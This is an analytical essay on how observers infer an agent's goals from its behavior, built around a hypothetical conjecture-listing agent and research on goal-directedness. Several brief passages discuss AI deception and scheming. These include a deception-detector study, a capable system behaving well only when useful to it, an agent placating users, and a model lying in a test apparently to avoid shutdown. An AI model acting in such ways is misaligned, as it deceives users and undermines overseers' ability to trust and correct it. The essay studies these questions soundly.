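Trust in the search is a belief, and a planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense combines an agent's beliefs with its reasoning. An agent's beliefs can hide its goal even if it reasons perfectly. In their example, Alice has a full house in a poker game, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely given the cards, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, and two goals that are exact opposites in this hand could each explain why. She may want to win the money and believe, going by the odds, that Bob doesn't have the tens. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him by flattering his ego, and believe from his confidence that he does have them.

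The conjecture agent shows the trade-off in numbers. Suppose it values a true entry at 1 and a false one at −9, and thinks that a survivor has a 95 percent chance of being true. The expected utility of listing a survivor is

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5.

A second agent thinks that survivors are true only half the time, but values a true entry at 1.9 and a false one at −0.9. For this agent, the expected utility is

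0.5 × 1.9 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5.

Only the products of probability and utility affect the choice, so the observer can attribute a different belief to the agent and make up for it by attributing different utilities. To separate the agent's beliefs from its utilities, the observer needs other evidence of what the agent believes. Bets would help, but only if a dollar is worth as much to the agent when the conjecture is true as when it is false.

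Researchers who study deception in AI systems have the same difficulty, as Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two lets us reasonably guess the third. With animals, we can usually take the desires for granted, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations, so we can infer beliefs from actions. With a language model, we are often unsure of both its beliefs and its goals, and too many combinations of the two could explain its actions.

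Smith and colleagues told Gemini, Google's language model, that it was Qwen, a different model, and it kept claiming to be Qwen. It may have known that it was Gemini and misled the user, or it may have believed what it had read and answered honestly. Smith and colleagues favor the second explanation, because they found it very hard to get Gemini to give up the claim, while an instruction to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They also warn that several sets of beliefs and goals may predict the same behavior in every situation we care about, in which case there may be no further fact about which set a system has.

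### Inferring the goals of limited agents

People judge each other's goals and mistakes every day, and they often agree. The theorem applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behavior looks like, and that people did not learn these assumptions from observation. They call these normative assumptions. An interpreter who follows Lewis's Principle of Charity similarly assumes in advance what kinds of desires to expect. Several methods show how much an observer can learn with such assumptions.

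*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) takes the possible mistakes as given and studies how to infer how much a person minds one kind compared with another. An observer watches the person make yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. Under certain conditions, the observer can identify the person's preferences exactly, even if the person does not decide optimally, and this is easier when the decisions are more uncertain. The conjecture agent shows why uncertainty can help. If every conjecture were plainly true or plainly false, the agent would make the same list however much it minded false entries. If some conjectures were about 90 percent likely to be true, the point at which it stopped listing them would show how much it minded. But this measurement assumes that the agent minds false entries at all.

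Most other methods assume that people choose the best action apart from random noise. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, point out that this assumption can wrongly imply that a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit prefers smoking. Evans and his coauthors therefore replaced some of the noise with specific flaws. Their simulated agents can have false beliefs and can be inconsistently impatient, preferring $100 today to $110 tomorrow but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. A naive agent doesn't foresee that it will change its mind as the reward gets closer, while a sophisticated one does.

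The agents walk around a small grid to find somewhere to eat. A naive agent sets off for a vegetarian cafe but goes into a donut store it passes on the way. A sophisticated agent with similar preferences takes a longer route to avoid the donuts. Given a record of such walks, the program calculates how probable each combination of preferences, beliefs, impatience and noise is. In one test, the agent ended up at the donut store twice and at the cafe once, by the long route. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe. A version without inconsistent impatience inferred that the agent preferred donuts and attributed the long route to noise. When Evans and colleagues showed the same walks to 50 people, 54 percent said that the agent preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 points, so the result is consistent with an even split and is only weak evidence that people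 make the same inferences as the program.

A false belief could also explain the agent's route. The long route to the cafe also led past a closed noodle shop, so the agent might have been avoiding donuts, or it might have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. When Evans and colleagues did not tell people what the agent wanted or knew, explanations based on preferences and false beliefs did better than those based on temptation, for both the program and the people.

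The figure of 0.59 depends on which flaws the program included and on their prior probabilities. Evans and colleagues treated all values within fixed limits as equally likely, and when they made high levels of noise less likely, the probability that the agent preferred the cafe rose. They could judge the results only against human opinion, and they list finding a better standard as a priority.

Another common limitation is that agents can't plan very far ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models agents that search for a plan until they run out of a limited budget, carry out the part they have found, and then search again. The main test was a maze with locked doors, keys that work only once, and three gems. In one run, the agent used its only key on the first of the doors in front of the blue gem, when it should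 have collected two other keys first, so it could no longer reach the gem. The paper's goal-inference method still identified the blue gem as its goal. In a pilot study with eight people and ten runs, the method's estimates correlated at 0.89 with people's average judgments. For a method that assumed random errors, the correlation was 0.51, because it treated turning back as a likely slip instead of a sign of a new plan.

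The method was less accurate when its model of the planner was wrong. In a second test, agents stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. Three quarters of the way through, the method's top guess was right 87 percent of the time if the agents estimated their distance from the goal as the method assumed, but only 43 percent of the time if they used a cruder estimate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute this partly to how random the second group's behavior was. They also acknowledge two assumptions that matter more for goals and surrogates, which are that the observer starts with a short list of possible goals and that every goal on it is final. An agent that wants the blue gem and an agent that wants the money it would fetch take the same path through the maze, and the method is not designed to tell them apart. The observer of the conjecture agent, however, wants to know whether survival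 is a final goal or a means to truth.

In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) also estimate how much computation each agent uses. They describe an agent that goes to an orange star when both an orange and a blue star are easy to find, but goes to the blue one when finding a path to the orange one takes more search. A limited search can explain this change, but a method based on random errors can't, because the rewards and the length of the best path stay the same.

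In their first experiment, they simulated five agents that looked between 1 and 20 steps ahead in mazes with five exits. Their method predicted 44 percent of the agents' next moves, compared with 20 percent for a method based on random errors. It recovered the search depths almost perfectly, so they attribute its remaining errors to wrong estimates of what the exits were worth to the agents. Planning ability was easier to recover than the goal, even though the simulated agents planned exactly as the method assumed.

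The advantage was much smaller with human players. In a game in which a speaker describes a color for a listener to pick out, all the methods identified the speaker's target between 82 and 84 percent of the time. In chess, the method predicted 44.17 percent of moves, compared with 43.77 percent for an existing method that adjusted a different part of the search. The estimated search budgets were plausible, since they rose with the player's rating and with the time allowed per move. But Jacob and colleagues assumed that every chess player wanted to win, so a player deliberately losing to a child would have appeared to have a very small budget.

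### Measuring ability separately

An observer can limit the possible planners in a different way, by testing what the agent can do before asking what it wants. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, do this for language models. They define goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance within the agent's abilities − random performance).

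A score of 1 means the agent makes full use of its abilities, however modest they are, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance. Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices would give 15 cm on average, and full use of its abilities would give 18 cm. If it builds a tower of 16.5 cm, its score is 0.5.

Everitt and colleagues gave each model the parts of the task separately to find out what it could do. In one part, the model estimated the height of a single block with an instrument that had random errors but could be used any number of times. They measured the errors in its estimates, then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always used the two blocks it judged tallest. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities, especially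 on tasks that required measurement. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, remarked that it should probably measure again, and started building. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but it still did not make full use of its abilities.

An observer could test the conjecture agent in the same way. Suppose it readily searches past one million when asked to find a counterexample to a particular conjecture, but never when deciding what to list. Lack of ability would then not explain why it stops at one million. The agent might still want truth and believe that one million is far enough, so the test narrows down what its planner could be but doesn't settle what the agent believes.

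Everitt and colleagues also measure only how well a model pursues the goal in its instructions. A low score could mean that the model pursues the tallest tower with little effort, or that it competently pursues something else. They mention that developers may have trained some models to give short answers and finish quickly, which would conflict with careful measurement. The scores also depend on the assumption that a small task demands less commitment than a large one. If a model put less effort into the small tasks, the observer would underestimate its abilities and overestimate its goal-directedness.

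High scores can also be misleading. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behavior becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems become more capable, because a system with other goals may behave well when that is useful to it. If the conjecture agent wanted only survivors but expected its users to replace it for careless work, it too might start searching past one million.

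## Goals as the pattern that best predicts behavior

An observer can explain the conjecture agent's behavior with many combinations of goals, beliefs and flaws, but only some of them help predict what it will do next. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made predictive power the test of having a goal. In his view, an agent has the beliefs and desires in the interpretation that best predicts its behavior, and nothing more is required to have them.

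### Three ways to predict a system

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three strategies of prediction, which it calls stances. An observer who takes the physical stance predicts a system's behavior from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. A cook does this on a small scale when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. An observer who takes the design stance ignores most of the physical details and assumes that the system will do what it was designed to do. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If someone fills the clock with liquid helium, this prediction fails and the observer has to return to the physical stance.

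An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predicts that it will act on them. As a rule, the agent ought to believe the truths that matter to it and that it has had a chance to learn, so a false belief needs a special explanation, such as an illusion or a lie. It ought to want basic things such as food and comfort, and whatever it believes is the best way to get them. The strategy works very well for people, and to some extent for clams, chess programs and thermostats.

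Dennett's test excludes interpretations that give us no new predictions. He imagines a lectern that believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. The lectern does exactly what a rational agent with that belief and desire would do, but we already knew it would stay where it was, and we chose the belief and desire to fit. The test excludes the trivial utility function that fits any policy for the same reason.

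Robert Nozick also objected that Martians with perfect knowledge of physics could predict everything people do without treating anyone as an agent. If having beliefs means being predictable from the intentional stance, people would apparently have beliefs only for observers who know less than the Martians.

Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors by telephone. They can predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords, but they may not notice that countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have had the same effect on the market. All these movements have in common that they are ways of ordering 500 shares. An observer can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but that choice doesn't affect how well the stance works.

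### Patterns and noise

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives a more exact account of what makes a pattern objective. He prints grids of 900 black and white dots, in ten rows of 90. Reporting such a grid dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the grid shows five black bars with a few stray dots, a shorter message is enough, such as "ten black, ten white, and so on in every row, with the following exceptions". Dennett holds that a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot report, whether or not anyone has found that description.

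His larger example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its eight neighbors are on, turns on (or stays on) if exactly three are, and is otherwise off. Anyone can predict the whole grid perfectly from this rule. But some groups of cells, called gliders, keep reappearing a little further along a diagonal, and an observer who notices them can predict much of what will happen without updating each cell. A big enough arrangement of cells could run a chess program. An observer who recognized the program could guess its next move by looking for a good one, without updating trillions of cells.

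Of the conjecture agent's 100 decisions, 98 fit the survival ascription and 90 fit the truth ascription. Reporting the decisions one by one takes 100 bits. If the reader knows which conjectures survive the search, an observer can instead report "it lists survivors" and identify the two exceptions in about 12 bits. If the reader knows which conjectures are true, the observer can report "it lists truths" and identify the ten exceptions in about 44 bits. Both messages are shorter than the full report as long as the rule takes only a few bits to state, so both patterns are real by Dennett's criterion.

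The survival pattern has fewer exceptions, but Dennett doesn't think the pattern with fewer exceptions is always better. He imagines two people who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and allows for 5 percent error. Both get rich, and Jones may do better because he has time to make more bets. For the conjecture agent, survival is also the easier pattern to use, since a gambler only has to run the search. But a gambler who assumes that the agent wants truth and treats survival as proof will make the same bets.

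### What the thermostat shows

A thermostat behaves as if it believed that the room was too cold and wanted to warm it. Dennett is willing to call this a belief, but points out that little of it concerns rooms or warmth. The same device, connected to other equipment, could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Its states require only that something is too low and that a certain action will raise it.

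Dennett then imagines giving the thermostat an eye to recognize shivering people, an ear to hear complaints, and enough knowledge of geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is cold. He also lets it buy its own fuel and check the weather stripping. Each addition makes it harder to use the device for anything except keeping a room warm, until only one interpretation is practical. Dennett sees no point at which real beliefs replace imitations, so in his view the difference between a thermostat and a person is one of degree, though it is enormous.

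The conjecture agent is closer to the plain thermostat. Suppose some users want true conjectures, while others only want conjectures they can rely on in calculations that never go past one million. The same agent serves both groups without changes to its parts, so nothing about how it works ties it to truth. If it could also check proofs, follow Haselgrove's argument and remove an entry when it received a counterexample, it would no longer suit the second group, because it would remove conjectures they could safely use.

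*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a condition that leads to a similar result, which is that a goal should explain what unites behaviors that share no single mechanism. For example, an animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many different signals. Probably no single chemical explanation covers just those cases, so a description of the mechanism would miss what they have in common, which is that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. In the conjecture agent, a single mechanism, the search, accounts for every entry, so there is no need to ascribe either goal to it. An agent that also used proofs and other people's counterexamples would meet the condition. Its goal would be truth, because those methods have little in common except that they help to separate truth from falsehood.

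Dennett's account therefore doesn't favor truth as the goal of the agent as it stands. It slightly favors survival because that description is more convenient, but an observer can predict the same entries from the design stance by assuming the agent will run its program.

### Charity and naturalness

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) groups Dennett with Donald Davidson under interpretationism, the view that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in a way that others can interpret as rational given those beliefs and desires. Davidson imagined an interpreter who must work out what a speaker believes, wants and means from what the speaker says and does. He argued that the interpreter can't begin without a principle of charity, the assumption that the speaker is mostly consistent, believes mostly truths and wants mostly good things, all by the interpreter's own standards.

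For the conjecture agent, charity about beliefs conflicts with charity about desires. If the agent wants survivors, it needs no false beliefs, because it believes only that Pólya's conjecture survives the search. If it wants truth, it believes the conjecture itself, which is false. But hardly anyone would want a list of survivors for its own sake, so charity about desires favors truth as the goal. Davidson allowed interpreters to ascribe mistakes that they can explain, and this one is easy to explain, so on balance his principle also favors truth as the goal. But he also argued in *Thought and Talk* (1975) that only a creature that interprets the speech of others can have thoughts, so he would probably have ascribed neither goal to a device that only makes lists.

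Lewis's principle of charity also favors truth, because it tells an interpreter to ascribe desires like ours. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis added another limit. Some properties are more natural than others, meaning that they mark real similarities between things, and an interpreter should prefer to ascribe thoughts about natural properties. The usual illustration is Nelson Goodman's invented property "grue". Something is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and no one examines it before then. Until that date, a jeweler who expects emeralds to be green behaves just like one who expects them to be grue. Lewis would ascribe the belief that emeralds are green, because green is the more natural property.

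"Has no counterexample up to one million" resembles "grue", since nothing about numbers makes that cutoff special. "Has no counterexample", which is truth, therefore seems more natural. But the cutoff isn't arbitrary for this agent, because its search stops there. An observer could also leave the number out and describe the surrogate as "the program reports no counterexample", which is an ordinary fact about a machine. It is hard to say whether truth is more natural than that. Naturalness is also only one of several considerations for Lewis. If the agent understood Tanaka's counterexample and kept Pólya's conjecture anyway, the goal of truth would explain its behavior poorly, however natural truth is.

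### Comparing agents with devices

Some researchers have tried to turn Dennett's test into a calculation. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, describe a device by a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent by the function it optimizes. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable it is that a system is an agent, given its behavior:

P(agent | behavior) = P(behavior | agent) P(agent) / [P(behavior | agent) P(agent) + P(behavior | device) P(device)].

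To calculate how probable the behavior would be if an agent produced it, the observer averages over possible goals, giving simpler goals more weight. The observer assumes that the agent takes the best action for its goal, except for an occasional random action. Orseau and colleagues illustrate the method with an object that moves around a small grid.

Suppose a mouse passes eight junctions and turns toward a piece of cheese at each one. If the mouse is a device with a fixed list of left and right turns, and all 256 lists are equally likely, the probability of these turns is 1/256, or about 0.004. Now suppose it is an agent with one of ten equally likely goals, one of which is getting cheese, and that an agent with that goal turns toward it 95 percent of the time. That goal alone contributes 0.1 × 0.95⁸, or about 0.066, to the probability of these turns. They are therefore about 17 times as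 probable if the mouse is an agent, or more if other goals also predict them.

The result depends on which devices the observer considers. A device that always turns toward the smell of cheese would make all eight turns, so the agent hypothesis loses its advantage if the observer thinks such a device is as likely as a mouse that wants cheese. The same problem arises for the conjecture agent. The short rule "run the search and list the survivors" accounts for its behavior, so the calculation could easily classify it as a device and ascribe neither goal to it.

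### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start with a particular utility function U and ask how well the hypothesis that an agent is optimizing U predicts what it does. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a policy π, it is

MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log (1/|dom(D)|) ) ].

D is a decision, Pa_D is the information the decision depends on, and |dom(D)| is the number of available actions. E_π averages over what the agent actually does. π* is a model of how an agent with the goal U would behave, and the maximum is over all such models. These models cover every level of skill, so an agent can have a goal without being good at achieving it.

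In the main example, a mouse in the middle of a corridor sees a piece of cheese, which is equally likely to be on its left or its right. It moves toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. The calculation has five steps:

1. Draw a causal model. The position of the cheese affects the mouse's move, and together they determine whether it gets the cheese.
2. Choose a utility function to test. Here it is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.
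3. For each level of average utility that a mouse could reach, find the most random policy that reaches it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and its level of success. Here, these policies move toward the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)), where β measures how reliably the mouse pursues the goal.
4. Find the policy of this kind that best predicts the mouse. It has β = ln 2, which gives a probability of 2/(2 + 1/2) = 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.
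5. Subtract the score for predicting the moves by tossing a coin, ln(1/2) ≈ −0.69. The result is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two moves. Rescaling the utility function doesn't change the score. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

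They also prove that an agent always scores 0 for a utility function that its decisions cannot affect. The conjecture agent therefore scores 0 for the goal that Pólya's conjecture be true, since nothing it writes on its list affects whether the conjecture is true. It can still score above 0 for the goal of having only true conjectures on the list.

However, the agent gets the same score for wanting survivors. Suppose it never makes a mistake. Its decision depends only on the result of the search, and if survival makes truth likely enough, the single best policy for either goal is to list the survivors and leave out the rest. Both goals therefore get the maximum score of 0.69 per decision.

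Slips can break the tie between the goals only if the observer already knows how much the agent would mind a false entry. Suppose half of all proposed conjectures survive, and the agent makes the wrong decision 10 percent of the time, equally often for survivors and non-survivors. If a listed survivor is worth 1 and a listed non-survivor −1, the survival goal scores 0.37. For the truth goal, let a true entry be worth 1 and a false one −9, with a 95 percent chance that a survivor is true. Leaving off a survivor then loses only 0.5 on average, while listing a non-survivor loses 9. The models predict more slips where slips lose less, so the truth model predicts far more slips with survivors than the agent makes, and the truth goal scores only 0.21. But if the observer changes the value of a false entry to about −0.9, the two kinds of slip lose the same amount and the truth goal also scores 0.37.

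### Empty mazes and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard criticize this measure with variations on the mouse example. In one, the maze contains no cheese. Every route is then equally good, so the measure can't distinguish a mouse searching hard for cheese from one wandering about, and both score 0. Rajcic and Søgaard add that 0 is also the highest possible score in such a maze, so all behavior there counts as equally directed toward the cheese.

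This objection is weak if the score measures evidence, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest reading it as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. On that reading, an empty maze just provides no evidence. The objection is much stronger against anyone who thinks that having a goal consists in having a high score, because a hungry mouse doesn't stop wanting cheese when someone takes the cheese away. Anyone with that view would have to count what the mouse would do in other mazes.

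In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say the formal model determines whether MacDermott and colleagues' result about utilities an agent can't affect applies here, since the mouse's moves could lead to different states with the same utility. But the score is 0 either way, because if every move has the same utility, all policies do equally well and the most random one is a coin toss.

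Dennett could agree with Rajcic and Søgaard that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, and still hold that the score is objective, because how well a given model fits is an objective matter. Their point that the same behavior can fit a goal with or without some further condition is harder to answer. Even if we say that the mouse's goal is to obtain the cheese, we haven't said whether legally owning it would be enough. The observer has to decide which candidates to test. MacDermott and colleagues extend their measure to cases in which the utility function is unknown, but the observer still chooses the class of functions to search.

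An agent's goal may also be less specific than the words an observer uses for it. Dennett imagines a diner who orders baked beans with no number in mind, and a waiter who asks how many. He thinks speaking often forces people to express more exact desires than they had before. Likewise, nothing in the conjecture agent may correspond to the distinction between "true" and "survives the search".

### Attributing goals and beliefs together

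In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) try to describe every combination of goal and belief that would make sense of a system's behavior. They assume that the observer knows the system's policy, including how it would respond to inputs it never receives. The observer then imagines an environment that reacts to the system's actions and in which an event called success may occur. The system can't see whether success has occurred. If no other policy has a better chance of bringing about success at least once, the observer may ascribe to the system the belief that it is in this environment and the goal of achieving success.

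Every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. For example, any policy is optimal in an environment where success is certain. An interpretation that makes the system's policy the only optimal one exists exactly when the policy involves no randomness, and even then there is usually more than one.

For a single decision by the conjecture agent, an observer could imagine an environment in which most conjectures that survive are true, and define success as listing the conjecture if and only if it is true. The observer could also define success as listing the conjecture if and only if it survives. The agent's policy is optimal under both definitions. McGregor and colleagues regard the availability of several interpretations as a strength of their framework, because it reflects Dennett's idea that an observer has choices about how to apply the intentional stance.

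In McGregor and colleagues' framework, an agent's behavior alone also doesn't determine which beliefs it has. Suppose a castaway has two buttons, one of which sends a distress signal, and no way to tell whether a signal has gone out. She presses the left button and then the right one. Pressing the left button taught her nothing, so by ordinary reasoning each button is still equally likely to be the one that works. But we would also expect her to press the right button if she had become certain that the left one had failed. McGregor and colleagues prove that an observer can always update the ascribed beliefs in this second way, which they call value-laden filtering, by assuming at each step that the goal has not yet been achieved. They also show how to construct another interpretation of the same behavior in which the beliefs follow the ordinary rule.

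### When two ascriptions predict equally well

W. V. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that two translators could produce manuals for the same language that both fit everything its speakers say and do but give its sentences different meanings. He held that there is then no further fact about which manual is right. Davidson and Dennett accept this and extend it to beliefs and desires, though they disagree about how much it matters.

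Davidson compares rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. A temperature of 32 on one scale is 0 on the other, and nobody concludes that temperature is unreal. Dennett thinks this comparison understates the problem. In his example, Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella differently, and Brown predicts that she will kill herself while Jones predicts that she won't. Even if Brown is right, Jones may do better on other predictions, and both may have equally good records over the years. Each treats his own failures as noise. Dennett concludes that two different patterns can be equally real, and that there is then no deeper fact about which set of beliefs and desires is Ella's.

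Truth and survival imply different things about which entries are mistakes, so they are not two scales for the same quantity. They better fit another of Dennett's examples, in which two people agree exactly about what a machine will do but disagree about which program it is running, and therefore about which of its outputs are errors. Dennett says there is no answer to which program it is really running. If the conjecture agent can respond only to its own search, he would presumably say the same about whether Pólya's conjecture is a mistake by the agent's own standard.

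Dennett's view still rules out some interpretations. Suppose the agent can follow a calculation, receives Tanaka's number and keeps the conjecture. Someone who says the agent's goal is truth might reply that the agent distrusts the sender. If the agent checks the sum itself and still keeps the conjecture, that person needs another excuse. Dennett says that such excuses can refute an interpretation as they become more far-fetched. His example is the excuse that a woman didn't know her gun was loaded because she mistook the bullets for chocolates in foil. This gives an observer a reason to reject some of the flawed planners that could otherwise make any goal fit the behavior, although Dennett has no exact rule for when to stop accepting excuses.

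Realists reply that an interpretation predicts well because it matches something inside the agent. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs and desires are structures in the brain, and that behavior reveals them imperfectly because other processes interfere. On this view, two interpretations can fit behavior equally well even though only one is true. Dennett's grids show why this could be right. He made the first set with a program that printed perfect bars and then added random dots, so the bars were there underneath the noise. But he made other grids by scattering dots more densely in some areas and then repeatedly sharpening the contrast. These also show bars, although no step drew one. He concludes that a clear pattern in behavior doesn't prove that there is a matching pattern in the brain, and he leaves that question to research.

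Other philosophers have looked for a stricter test of when a pattern is real. Data usually contain many patterns, as McAllister points out, so something has to distinguish those that correspond to a phenomenon in the world. Millhouse (2021) proposes asking how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having a given pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short program should be able to derive the interpretation from the system's physical states. This test would exclude many strained interpretations, but it may not help with the conjecture agent, because a program that reads the stored result of the search can output "believes that it is true" as easily as "believes that it survives".

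An observer can examine an agent's internal workings without accepting Fodor's realism. The post *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* defends Dennett's approach but concedes that, in practice, an observer probably needs to know a system's structure, because there may be no other manageable way to predict what it will do. That knowledge matters most in new situations, such as the arrival of Tanaka's number, where correct predictions of the conjecture agent's past entries don't show what it will do next.

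### Ascribing goals to language models

Interpretationism has become important in disputes about language models. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine the view that a language model has no beliefs or desires and is a tool for passing on what people have written, like a library or a photocopier. They defend this view against the objection that models write new sentences. A simple program could replace "Shakespeare" with "Barack Obama" in "Shakespeare was born in 1564". The resulting sentence would be new and false, but its meaning would still come from sentences that people wrote.

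Lederman and Mahowald find it harder to explain how a model can invent a name for something new and then use it for that thing, since no earlier text used the name that way. Beliefs, desires and intentions would explain this more simply. They therefore argue that anyone who thinks interpretationism may be true should treat these cases as evidence that language models have such states. But the argument doesn't show which desires a model has. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman take up that question in *What Does ChatGPT Want?*, also from an interpretationist point of view.

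*AI Wellbeing* discusses simulated characters that use a language model to plan their actions, and one of them shows how difficult it can be to identify an agent's goal from its behavior. The character's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. Assuming that the character wants a party predicts much of its behavior, but so does assuming that it wants to act in keeping with its description. Deleting the party from the description would not clearly show which goal it has. If the character then forgot about the party, it might never have wanted one, or the deletion might have removed the desire.

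In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025) warn against hasty conclusions about whether AI systems scheme, which means secretly pursuing goals that their developers did not intend. They compare research on this question with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers credited their animals with too many human traits, relied heavily on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what they were looking for. Dennett's test does not justify doing the same with AI, because it requires a goal to predict behavior, and some goal could explain almost any striking transcript afterward. Suppose a model lies in a test, apparently to avoid shutdown. To show that it wants to keep running, researchers would have to predict in which other versions of the test it will lie, more accurately than someone who assumes that it is only continuing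 the story suggested by its prompt.

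## What the agent would do if goal and surrogate came apart

On the counterfactual account, how the conjecture agent would respond to Tanaka's number determines what its goal is. An agent has a goal, and pursues a surrogate only as a means to it, if learning that the two diverge would make it drop the surrogate and keep pursuing the goal. If it would keep pursuing the surrogate instead, the surrogate was already its goal.

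An agent's goal can depend on what it would do if goal and surrogate diverged, even if they never do. Similarly, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. A doctor who relies on a blood test wants healthy patients if she would disregard a result she knew to be wrong, even if every result she ever sees is right. Two agents that have always behaved identically can therefore have different goals.

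But the agent has to learn that its goal and the surrogate diverge, so listing Pólya's conjecture doesn't count against truth being its goal.

### The conjecture agent and the counterexample

On the counterfactual account, the agent's goal is more likely to be truth if it understands Tanaka's counterexample and strikes Pólya's conjecture from its list, and more likely to be survival if it understands the counterexample but keeps the conjecture.

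Striking the conjecture is not enough to show that the agent wants truth, since an agent that removes whatever its users complain about would strike it too. The user can check for this by objecting to a true conjecture with a calculation that contains a mistake. An agent that wants truth should find the mistake and keep the conjecture, while one that wants to placate its users should remove it.

The agent might also want a list of conjectures with no known counterexample. Tanaka's number doesn't distinguish this goal from wanting truth, but Haselgrove's argument does. An agent that wanted truth and could follow Haselgrove's proof would have removed the entry in 1958, while one that wanted only conjectures with no known counterexample would have waited for Lehman's explicit one. Each such case rules out some goals but leaves others that agree on it, so the account has to rely on everything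 the agent would do across many cases. Saul Kripke argued that for a finite agent even this may not be enough, and for some goals nobody can present a case that distinguishes them.

The agent as first described only runs its search and can't receive a number from a user. It can't learn about the divergence, so there is no response the account could use to identify its goal. Engineers could add an input, but the response would then depend on what they connected it to. The agent would drop the conjecture if the input went to a routine that deletes refuted entries, and keep it if the input went to a complaints file. Neither result would show which goal the original agent had.

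### Intending an outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention with a different counterfactual. The counterfactual account breaks the link between surrogate and goal, whereas Ward and colleagues guarantee the outcome and ask whether the agent still has a reason to act. Under their definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided that the other action were guaranteed to cause the outcome too.

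In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If something else were going to destroy the car anyway, he would still start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

The formal definition compares the agent's policy π with an alternative policy π̂. A setting specifies everything the agent doesn't control. The agent intentionally causes certain outcomes in a setting if those outcomes belong to a set Y, and the setting to a set W, such that

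E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y fixed in the settings W as it would be under π],

and no smaller Y or W satisfies the inequality. (In full generality, each outcome has its own set of settings.) Y may contain several outcomes because people often act for several reasons at once. Someone might donate to charity to help others, to impress friends and to save tax, and not donate for any one of these alone. The requirement that Y and W be as small as possible excludes side effects such as the charity's newsletter.

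This definition distinguishes the conjecture agent's two goals even when they lead to the same behavior. The truth-seeking agent from earlier values a true entry at 1 and expects 0.5 from listing a survivor that is 95 percent likely to be true. The policy π is to list the survivor, and π̂ is to leave it off. If someone else were sure to add the conjecture whenever it was true, the agent could leave it off and expect 0.95. This satisfies the inequality, so the agent intentionally lists the conjecture if it is true. The guarantee doesn't need to cover the case where the conjecture is false, so the agent doesn't intentionally list a falsehood.

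An agent that wants survival gets 1 for any survivor on the list. A guarantee that covers only true survivors is worth just 0.95 to it, so to be worth 1 the guarantee has to cover false ones as well. Both agents list Pólya's conjecture, but only the agent that wants survival lists a falsehood intentionally. For the agent that wants truth, the false entry is the bad outcome of a risk it took, as when a patient dies in an operation meant to save him.

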